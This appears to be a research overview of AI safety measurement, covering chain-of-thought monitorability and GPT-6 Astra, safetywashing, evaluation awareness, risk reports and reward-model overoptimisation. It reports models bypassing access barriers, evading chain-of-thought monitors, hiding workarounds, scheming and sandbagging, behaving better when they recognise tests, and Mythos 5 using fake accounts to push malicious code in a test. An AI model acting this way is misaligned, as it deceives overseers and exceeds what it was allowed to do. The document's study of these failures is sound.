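E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B/(B + D√N),

where D is the number of labels and B is 3,400 for this family. With no labels, the formula gives 0.5, and as D grows, the error approaches E(N). For a model with 7 billion parameters and 10,000 labels, E(N) is about 0.10 and the second term adds about 0.05, for a total error of about 0.14 before rounding. Because D is multiplied by √N, larger models need fewer labels to get close to their minimum error. A simpler kind of probe, which reads only the last word fragment of the prompt, needs one more constant.

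Wu and Wei tested these laws as forecasts. They fitted the laws to at least three of the smallest models in a family and recorded a prediction for the next larger model before measuring it. The predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line extended through the two largest models in the fit was within 0.02 in 54% of cases. For Qwen2.5, 7 of 12 predictions were within 0.02 when the fit used three models, and 10 of 12 were when it used six.

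In 45 cases where a developer could reach a target error with either more labels or a larger model, the laws also identified the cheaper option 73% of the time. The best competing rule, which switches to the larger model once extra labels stop helping, was right 58% of the time. For Qwen2.5-32B, the laws predicted that a more complex probe would start to outperform the simpler one at 9,300 labels, and it did so at 9,100.

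A forecast miss of 0.02 is small next to 0.5 but large next to the best probes' results. If the true figure is 0.06, the forecast is off by a third. The constants also differ between model families. Doubling a model's size cuts the error by 24% in Qwen3.5 but only 7% in Ministral-3, so a developer needs results from several smaller models in the same family to make a forecast.

These results are compatible with the earlier study of vision models. A classifier trained on a million labelled examples can detect a pattern spread across thousands of neurons, while Zimmermann's participants had to understand one unit from a few pictures. Larger language models also encode more facts, which probably makes true and false statements easier to tell apart in their activations. The labels in the probe study describe the text given to a model rather than its later behaviour, so a probe may detect a harmful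 request almost perfectly without showing whether the model will refuse it.

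## How much does a model's written reasoning reveal?

Researchers use interpretability tools to try to recover a model's reasoning from its activations. Reasoning models also write out some of their reasoning before they answer or act, in a chain of thought that their developer can read. A model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step, so on hard problems it writes down intermediate results and reads them back in (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

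A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is easy to read but can mislead. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which chains of thought left out what had influenced an answer, or justified a decision the model had already made.

### A property of the model and its observer

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as the ability of a monitor, usually a second language model, to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. These properties may be misbehaviour, such as cheating on a coding task, or something harmless, such as using a hint.

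Monitoring can fail because the chain of thought lacks the relevant information or because the monitor fails to interpret it. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that skips writing "2 × 2 = 4" while doing long multiplication. The text is an incomplete record of the model's computation, but a monitor that can fill in the missing step can still interpret it, while another monitor might not. A monitorability score therefore depends on both the model and the monitor, and two models' scores are comparable only if they come from the same monitor.

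OpenAI's suite, published in December 2025, has 13 evaluations covering 24 environments, or task settings. They are of three types:

- **Intervention tests** change something in the task and ask whether the monitor can detect the effect. For example, researchers add a hint to a question, and the monitor has to judge whether the hint influenced the answer.
- **Process tests** use problems with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
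- **Outcome-property tests** use behaviour that researchers can check independently. In a coding task, they may know whether the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of solving the problem, and the monitor has to predict this.

### Scoring the monitor

OpenAI summarises the results with a score called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the formula as

g-mean² = TPR × TNR.

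The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the monitor flags a case when the property is present. The true negative rate (TNR) is how often it passes a case when the property is absent.

Suppose an agent cheats on 20 of 100 coding tasks. A monitor flags 16 of the 20 cheats and passes 72 of the 80 honest runs, so its TPR is 0.8, its TNR is 0.9 and their product, g-mean², is 0.72. A monitor that never flagged anything would be right about 80 of the 100 tasks but score zero. One that flagged tasks by coin toss would score about 0.25. Like AUROC, g-mean² does not depend on how rare misbehaviour is.

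Intervention tests need an extra calculation, because a model may give the hinted answer without relying on the hint. Say it gives that answer in 24 of 30 runs with the hint and in 6 of 30 runs without it. The hint raises the rate from 20% to 80%, so it accounts for at least

(0.80 − 0.20)/0.80 = 75%

of the hinted answers. A good monitor should therefore find signs of the hint's influence in at least 18 of the 24 runs.

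### The scaling results of December 2025

In almost every setting that OpenAI studied, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly. One exception was a test of sycophancy, in which models adjust their answers to please the user, where monitorability was very low.

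Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. When a model reasoned only briefly, OpenAI could recover some of the missing information by asking it a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint meaningfully. The model's new chain of thought was more useful to the monitor than its reply. OpenAI describes this result as preliminary.

To study how a model's size affects how easy it is to monitor, OpenAI trained models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. A smaller model that reasons for longer can be about as capable as a large one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor. OpenAI had expected that larger models might do more of their reasoning in activations rather than in writing, because they do more computation for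 each word they write.

Choosing the smaller model takes more computing power and can slightly reduce capability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and one was well off the trend.

OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its largest reinforcement-learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI warned that these were only two data points, and that monitorability might start to fall in significantly larger runs.

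One test did seem to show the monitor's score falling late in a training run, but Guan and colleagues later traced the fall to noise. The test concerned sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, and used hints that pointed to wrong answers. The original analysis kept every question on which the hint appeared to have some effect. With 30 runs per condition, nearly half of the questions on which the hint had no real effect would pass that filter by chance. The corrected method uses 60% of the runs to select questions with a clear effect and the other 40% to score the monitor. From about step 600 of the training run, too few questions qualified for OpenAI to report a score.

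### GPT-6 Astra

Less than nine months after the suite appeared, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", though many of the model's other alignment scores improved. When a barrier such as an access-denied error blocked a task, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. In simulated office work, without the usual instructions on when to ask for approval, the rate of unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases fell from 18.8% to 3.4%.

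These two tests measure what the model does. OpenAI's simulated deployment also produced fewer serious flags, but it identified misbehaviour by judging chains of thought, so its result is harder to interpret if that reasoning has become less informative.

Most of the evidence on monitorability under ordinary conditions, where testers do nothing to change what the model reveals, comes from the 2025 suite. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor and compared Astra with Sol at similar lengths of reasoning. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths, though the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. Monitors that saw everything also generally did worse with Astra, while those that saw only actions and outputs did better.

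OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought, which often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Astra's chains of thought were also empty or nearly empty more often. At medium reasoning effort, where they were much shorter than Sol's, Astra scored lower in almost every environment. In three environments, the gap mostly disappeared when both models reasoned at length.

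Length doesn't explain everything, however. In one set of health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed unrelated to the change. In coding tasks that could not be solved honestly, Sol's reasoning tended to include explicit statements that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra's often described the same sort of workaround as normal code organisation. OpenAI says this isn't necessarily deliberate concealment.

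The higher scores for action-only monitoring are also mixed evidence. In two environments, Astra really did improve, because its final answers acknowledged the researchers' intervention more often. In another, it scored better because it hid a violation less skilfully than Sol did, and there was no sign that it was trying any less hard.

Under adversarial conditions, where testers push a model to evade monitoring, Astra did so more successfully than Sol.

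OpenAI also found that Astra could do many more tasks without a chain of thought. Tests by the AI Security Institute, cited in the system card, suggest that the time horizon for such tasks may have grown about tenfold. If a model can complete a task without writing out its reasoning, a monitor can check only its actions.

### Was the architecture responsible?

Two days before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer. A conventional transformer, the design behind most language models, passes activations through its stack of layers once for each word fragment it writes. A looped transformer passes them through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before writing anything. Hashim reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said this might be the worst development for AI safety so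 far, if true.

Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of computation in current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports his statement in *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. If he is right, Astra doesn't do many times more sequential computation per word than older models, whether or not it loops.

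The same article includes a translation of Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), which offers a simpler explanation, that more capable models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need to write out less reasoning. Within the GPT-5.6 family, the smaller Luna needs 80% more text than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody has concluded from this that Sol is less interpretable. A model's written reasoning can therefore be short because the model is more capable, without any reasoning being hidden, but that doesn't make it easier to monitor.

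OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't account for Astra's increased ability to control what it writes in its chain of thought. But OpenAI makes no equally direct statement in the card about a different property, how much the model reveals when nobody asks it to hide anything.

Outside researchers can't run Astra with and without loops, but they can do this with small open models. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested two models from ByteDance's Ouro family, which let users choose the number of loops. The larger model has 48 layers and normally goes through them four times, for 192 layers of computation. The researchers raised the number of loops to six and eight.

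The evaluation used eight tasks in which the prompt contains either a suggested answer or a condition that should affect the answer. The score is the share of affected answers that the monitor flags, divided by the share that the added information accounts for, capped at 100%. In the hint example above, a monitor that flagged half of the hinted answers would score 0.50/0.75, or 67%.

| Standard conditions | Four loops | Six loops | Eight loops |
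|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro, 2.6 billion parameters | 72.2% | 72.2% | 71.9% |
| Ouro, 1.4 billion parameters | 71.0% | 70.2% | 68.8% |

The average scores stayed roughly flat, but scores on some tasks changed a lot. For the smaller model, going from four loops to eight lowered the score on science questions from 50% to 33% and raised it on health questions from 36% to 59%. Scores on three of the eight tasks were close to 100% throughout, so those tasks reveal little about the effect of looping. Without them, the average fell from 55.8% to 55.5% for the larger model and from 53.9% to 50.1% for the smaller one. In the study's adversarial tests, scores on three of the tasks fell more clearly.

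Wang and colleagues also compared another small looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six conventional models of similar size or depth. Under standard conditions, Nanbeige4.2-3B averaged 81%, while the conventional models averaged between 66% and 77%. This comparison is weaker evidence than the Ouro one because the models differ in training as well as design.

These results are evidence against the idea that looping by itself makes reasoning unreadable. But they are a poor guide to Astra, because the extra loops went beyond the Ouro models' default depth and hardly improved their accuracy, and the chains of thought stayed about as long as before. The concern about Astra is that a model might learn to use extra internal computation to do more while writing less. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models with and without loops, at a size where the loops make a real difference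 to capability.

### What the 2025 trend could have predicted

The December 2025 study varied the length of reasoning and the amounts of pretraining and reinforcement learning, but it did not compare conventional and looped designs. If Astra is recurrent, a forecast based on that study would have relied on an unsupported assumption that a new architecture behaves like the old one.

But a forecaster could have gone wrong even if the architecture hadn't changed. The study had found that short reasoning is harder to monitor, and that larger models at low effort are harder to monitor than smaller ones at high effort. Both findings fit the main cause that OpenAI identified in Astra, but they couldn't be used to predict how little Astra would write. Forecasters who can estimate monitorability at a given length of reasoning must also forecast how long the reasoning will be, which depends on how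 developers train the model.

Anwar and colleagues show that training can raise or lower monitorability without changing a model's size. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, to reason more briefly. A language model then rated its chains of thought from 0 to 4 on whether they contained all the necessary reasoning and whether a person could follow them. On graduate-level science questions, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 training steps. The researchers then rewarded the model for chains of thought that carried more information about its final output. This recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. The rating differs from g-mean², so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to OpenAI's tests.

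The flat reinforcement-learning result was the weakest basis for a forecast because it came from two runs, and OpenAI had said that larger runs might give different results. Astra doesn't show whether that warning was correct, since OpenAI changed its training in several ways at once and hasn't isolated the effect of a larger run.

Other developers have reported related problems. Davies and Bearman write that Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was "more challenging" to monitor than past models, although its chain of thought remained legible and informative, and that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. These reports make it less likely that the decline is specific to one company's architecture.

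### What developers disclose

Davies and Bearman, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose that developers regularly report five indicators. They drew up 21 candidates and scored each for qualities such as how informative it is and whether outsiders could verify it.

| Indicator | What developers would disclose |
|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw chains of thought and relevant design details, shared with qualified outsiders |
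| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the text, on a scale from 0 to 4 |
| Faithfulness | Results from several tests of whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that evades the monitoring system |
| Uplift | How much better monitors do with the chain of thought than with actions alone |

Access and architecture would have been the most useful indicator in Astra's case, because independent evaluators could have checked the reported design. Measuring faithfulness takes several tests because a chain of thought can be unfaithful in different ways. Adding a hint can reveal reasoning that justifies an answer after the fact. Rewording the chain of thought while keeping its apparent meaning can reveal whether the model relies on a hidden code, because its performance should drop if it does.

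Davies and Bearman audited disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind through mid-October 2026. All three companies received full marks for uplift and partial marks for the other four indicators. A partial mark typically means that a company reported on only one domain or method, or published summaries instead of raw data. Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting all five indicators is feasible because at least one developer has reported each of them. The evidence for this is weaker than they imply, because four of the five were only partially reported.

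Even with full marks, the companies' results aren't comparable, because the companies use different tasks, conditions and metrics. A common method is starting to spread. OpenAI released code for g-mean² and most of its datasets in April 2026, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used the method to compare the Beam model with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model of similar size. Developers would also have to agree on a monitor, because a stronger one can raise the score even if the model it observes hasn't changed.

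The scores on the five indicators depend partly on judgement because the rubric defined only the lowest and highest scores. Davies and Bearman say that close rankings are only indicative. They recommend repeating the audit with evaluators inside the companies or with an independent verification body, because public disclosures rest largely on the developers' own tests. They also acknowledge that disclosure may not be enough to preserve monitorability, since OpenAI reported the decline in Astra's monitorability and released the model anyway.

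## When do safety tests measure the wrong thing?

GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on several alignment tests, but its reasoning became harder to monitor. The better scores are evidence that it is safer only if those tests measure safety. Some jailbreak graders, interpretability tools and even whole benchmarks give precise numbers about the wrong thing. For example, some graders count incoherent answers as successful jailbreaks, and some interpretability tools "explain" networks with random weights.

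### Capability under another name

More capable models usually get more questions right, including those in many safety benchmarks. A developer can then present a larger model's higher score as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) calls this practice "safetywashing" and proposes a way to detect it.

They began by giving each of 26 chat models a general capability score. They collected the models' results on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MATH and the knowledge test MMLU, and rescaled each benchmark to have mean 0 and variance 1. Principal component analysis then finds the weighting of the benchmarks that spreads the models out most. The score of model i is

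cᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂,

where zᵢⱼ is its rescaled result on benchmark j and wⱼ is that benchmark's weight. This single number captured 71% of the variation in the results. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.6, for example, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.9.

Ren and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer. They did the same with training compute for the models where they could estimate it. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues call any correlation below 0.40 low.

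| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
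| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |

QuALITY is on the list because researchers use it in experiments on supervising models that know more than their supervisors. The two benchmarks with clearly negative correlations, on which more capable models did worse, concern what models tend to do, while ETHICS concerns what they know. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation with capability, because they found it hard to guess in advance which benchmarks would track it.

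Even two halves of one benchmark can correlate differently with capability. BBQ asks questions that invite a stereotyped answer. In one half, the passage doesn't contain the answer, and scores have a correlation of −0.37 with capability. In the other half, the passage does contain the answer, so the questions mostly test reading, and the correlation is 0.77. BBQ's creators included the second half only for comparison, but Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind reported scores on it as a safety result.

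Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20. The Brier score therefore mostly ranks different models by accuracy, which helps explain why the Princeton team's predictability scores rise with accuracy. The Brier score is still suitable for comparing calibration methods on a single model.

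The low correlations are imprecise because there were only 26 models. A correlation of 0.33 would have a 95% interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.65 if the models were independent, and the uncertainty is probably greater because several came from the same families. The high correlations may partly reflect the huge range of model sizes, since tiny models fail at almost everything. The same benchmarks might correlate much less strongly among leading models of similar capability.

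Later studies of single properties have found both strong and weak links to capability. Overall reliability closely tracked accuracy in the Princeton agent tests, but capability explained little of the variation in robustness that the AI Security Institute measured.

A property can be worth tracking even if it improves only because models become more capable. A hospital that wants fewer wrong answers about drug doses benefits as much from a larger model as from a new safety technique. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents. A high correlation with capability is a reason to doubt that safety research produced an improvement, but the improvement may still be real. Developers could report both the score and how far it exceeds what the model's capability predicts, as researchers do with effective robustness. But a model that makes half as many mistakes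 may not reduce total harm if people then give it far more dangerous work.

### When a benchmark's name promises too much

TruthfulQA measures only part of what its name suggests. Its 817 questions test whether a model repeats popular false beliefs. A model could answer all of them correctly and still lie to tell users what they want to hear. In the Ren study, more capable models did better on TruthfulQA but worse on sycophancy, so two tests that both seem to concern honesty gave opposite results.

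Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well language-model benchmarks meet this standard. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, nearly all published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model cut them to 522. A team of 29 experts then chose 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and recorded how each paper defined, tested and scored its subject.

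Of the papers reviewed, 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about two benchmarks in five had a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used error bars or statistical tests to compare results. Alignment benchmarks, which made up 8% of the sample, often tried to measure contested concepts such as "harmlessness".

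These counts depend on judgement, and two reviewers who independently read 46 of the papers agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.52). The sample also leaves out the private tests that developers use before a release, which could be better or worse than those in the sample.

A benchmark can be useful even if the definition of what it measures is contested. TruthfulQA, for example, is informative about misconceptions if its users claim no more than that. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers state one definition, list what it excludes, score its components separately and check whether unrelated skills affect the result. About a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed required answers in a fixed format, so a model could lose marks for formatting alone. Testing formatting separately would show how much it contributes to a low score.

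Better definitions don't help with a model that behaves well only during tests. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* described the company's alignment measurements as covering "relatively surface-level properties", which it considered enough for the chatbots of the time but not for future systems. It asked what would justify widely releasing a model that could do extreme harm but generally avoids it in the laboratory.

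### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to count how often the model writes in its chain of thought that the situation may be a test. This misses any awareness the model doesn't write down.

Researchers can also ask a model to tell records of tests from records of real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) built an open benchmark that measures both how well models recognise tests and how recognisable each test is. They found that two routine choices bias the results. Which model generated the real-use records accounted for 11% of the variance and could change how models ranked. Wording the question to suit one model could leave another performing near chance.

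Anthropic also looks for evaluation awareness in a model's activations. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each record from an automated behavioural audit, and a judge rates the signs of awareness from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means that awareness seems to have influenced a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 32% of records were rated 6 or more for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

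Evidence from earlier models also suggests that evaluation awareness is rising, although the measures differ. Anthropic reported that awareness rose steadily during the reinforcement learning of Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*. Longterm Wiki reports that awareness was so high in Opus 4.6, in early 2026, that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could not meaningfully assess the model's alignment. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Mythos Preview's system card, reports that mentions of being tested were about 30% more frequent in that model than in Opus 4.6, and that Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model worded them.

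Counts of how often models write that they are being tested may now be too low. Anthropic accidentally let the chains of thought of Mythos and Opus 4.7 affect their rewards during training, which may have taught them to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor.

### How much does awareness change the results?

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters for a safety test only if it changes how the model behaves. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a researcher described checking this by editing a model's reasoning. Removing passages in which the model recognised a test made covert behaviour more common, and inserting such passages into reasoning that lacked them made it less common. Neither edit changed the behaviour every time, perhaps because the model had several motives or because deleting the words left some awareness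 in place.

Training a model against misbehaviour can also make it more aware that it is being tested, which makes the training's benefits harder to judge. Longterm Wiki reports that training OpenAI's o3 model against scheming, or covertly pursuing unapproved goals, cut its rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, while its rate of test awareness rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. If these percentages describe comparable runs, the measured rise in awareness could directly explain at most 2.2 of the 12.6 percentage points of improvement. The rest would need another explanation, which could include awareness that the measure didn't detect.

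In a 2026 cybersecurity exercise, the AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet and lacked the safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%. The actions included using fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether the reason was better training or awareness of the test.

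Making tests more realistic has a limited effect on whether models recognize them as tests. According to Longterm Wiki, models in one set of scheming tests gave a probability of 0.90 to 0.98 that the scenario was a test, and rewriting the scenarios lowered this only to between 0.80 and 0.90. Evaluators can also replay real users' conversations, which look much more like ordinary use.

Developers can instead aim for models that behave the same way whether or not they recognise a test. Anthropic asks this of Claude in its constitution, which sets out how its models should behave. To check, evaluators would have to raise or lower a model's awareness of being tested and measure how its behaviour changes, as in the FAR.AI talk. cheema's main complaint is that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives almost no estimate of this effect. The 43% figure indicates that awareness often influenced the model's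 choices, but it does not measure how much worse the model would have behaved without that awareness.

### Can many imperfect tests establish low risk?

Developers don't rely on a single test. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as very low, but not negligible. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to low, while noting that the evidence could still support a rating of very low.

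Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this rating on eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that monitoring would probably prevent much of the harm. Another is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic's evidence for this claim is its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It says each of these alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and it draws the stronger conclusion from all four together.

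Combining evidence works well if the sources of error are different. Suppose a dangerous model has a 50% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, and a safe model always passes. Passing all ten then cuts the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of about 1,000. But if a dangerous model has a 20% chance of recognising every test and behaving well throughout, passing all ten cuts the odds by a factor of only about five. A hundred more tests of the same kind would hardly reduce the odds further. Evidence that doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour, such as limits on what it can do, is therefore especially valuable.

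In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, rather than that alignment training or safeguards had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples missing from the public version.

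The review was brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is not an independent test of the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited also goes out of date quickly. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold in a year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the risk that models speed up research dangerously. METR had more access for this review. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that the equivalent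 section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support rating the risk as very low.

Anthropic acknowledges several of these weaknesses in its August report: evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and their capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. It still considers the combined evidence sufficient for a rating of low.

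Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders can't yet verify such ratings, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI and companies' claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute. She wants companies and independent investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions, though she accepts that companies will need to redact some information to protect their intellectual property. METR's experience with the withheld examples supports her case, since people who read only the public report could have thought the monitoring was stronger than it was.

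## Do safety properties follow scaling laws?

If safety properties scaled smoothly, without the sudden changes that Anthropic's August report allows for, developers could measure them on small models and forecast them for large ones. This sometimes works, as with interpretability probes, whose error fell regularly enough with model size within one family to forecast the next model's error. But OpenAI could not have used its 2025 monitorability trends to forecast how far monitorability would drop in GPT-6 Astra.

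### From loss to behaviour

The most dependable scaling laws are for loss, a model's average error at predicting text, which falls as a power law as model size, data and compute grow. But loss is averaged over many kinds of text, so a large change in one skill barely affects it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives an example from the GPT-3 era. Loss fell steadily with model size, while accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

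*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on how performance on specific tasks changes with loss. After rescaling, performance closely followed a straight line in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss tracks capability, even across different architectures, as long as the pretraining data stays the same, but developers usually change that data between model generations.

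Safety behaviour is only indirectly related to pretraining loss. Pretraining trains a model to imitate what people write, including their mistakes, and developers shape refusals and honesty mostly in later training. Two models with the same pretraining loss can therefore respond very differently to a request for help with a crime.

### Over-optimising a reward model

An early success concerned the narrower question of how language models learn to exploit reward models. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which one they would prefer. The reward model makes mistakes, and with enough training the language model learns to exploit them. Its score then keeps rising while people like its answers less.

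Measuring this with human judges would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and check smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score R.

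They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

for best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. For reinforcement learning it followed

R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers.

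Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The constants also changed smoothly with the proxy's size, so the researchers could predict the peak gold score for proxies of different sizes. The size of the language model mattered little, though they compared only two sizes. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's score and no clear scaling law for the amount of preference data.

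Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since proposed a law for the data. They derive that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Whichever of the two terms is smaller limits the gain. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, √log M fitted the peak gold score well, with an R² of 0.95 to 0.99. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. Extra data therefore brings quickly diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%.

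*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. A quadratic in d fit about as well, so the exact formula is uncertain even where the general shape is clear.

These laws work under favourable conditions, where the gold score is continuous and researchers change one thing at a time. The laws also don't give a common scale for different training methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. Each of these studies used a model in place of human judges, so none establishes how soon people would notice the decline.

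### When larger models do worse

Other behaviours reverse direction as models get larger. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a contest, described in *Inverse Scaling*, to find tasks on which larger models do worse. They tested 99 submissions on models whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude, including private models that contestants couldn't tune their tasks to. Eleven submissions won third prizes, and none met the criteria for a higher prize.

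The winning tasks suggest four causes. Larger models may rely more on memorised text than on the prompt, for instance finishing a famous quotation when the user has asked for a different ending. They may imitate people's faulty logic. They may answer an easier question than the one asked, such as the same question without its "not". They may also learn the wrong lesson from examples in the prompt, such as judging a bet by its outcome instead of its odds.

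Several of these trends later reversed. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance recovered in sufficiently large models on six of the eleven tasks. When the prompt included one worked example, all eleven trends became U-shaped or flat. On the contest's prompt-injection task, performance instead improved at first and then got worse. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted the wrong direction.

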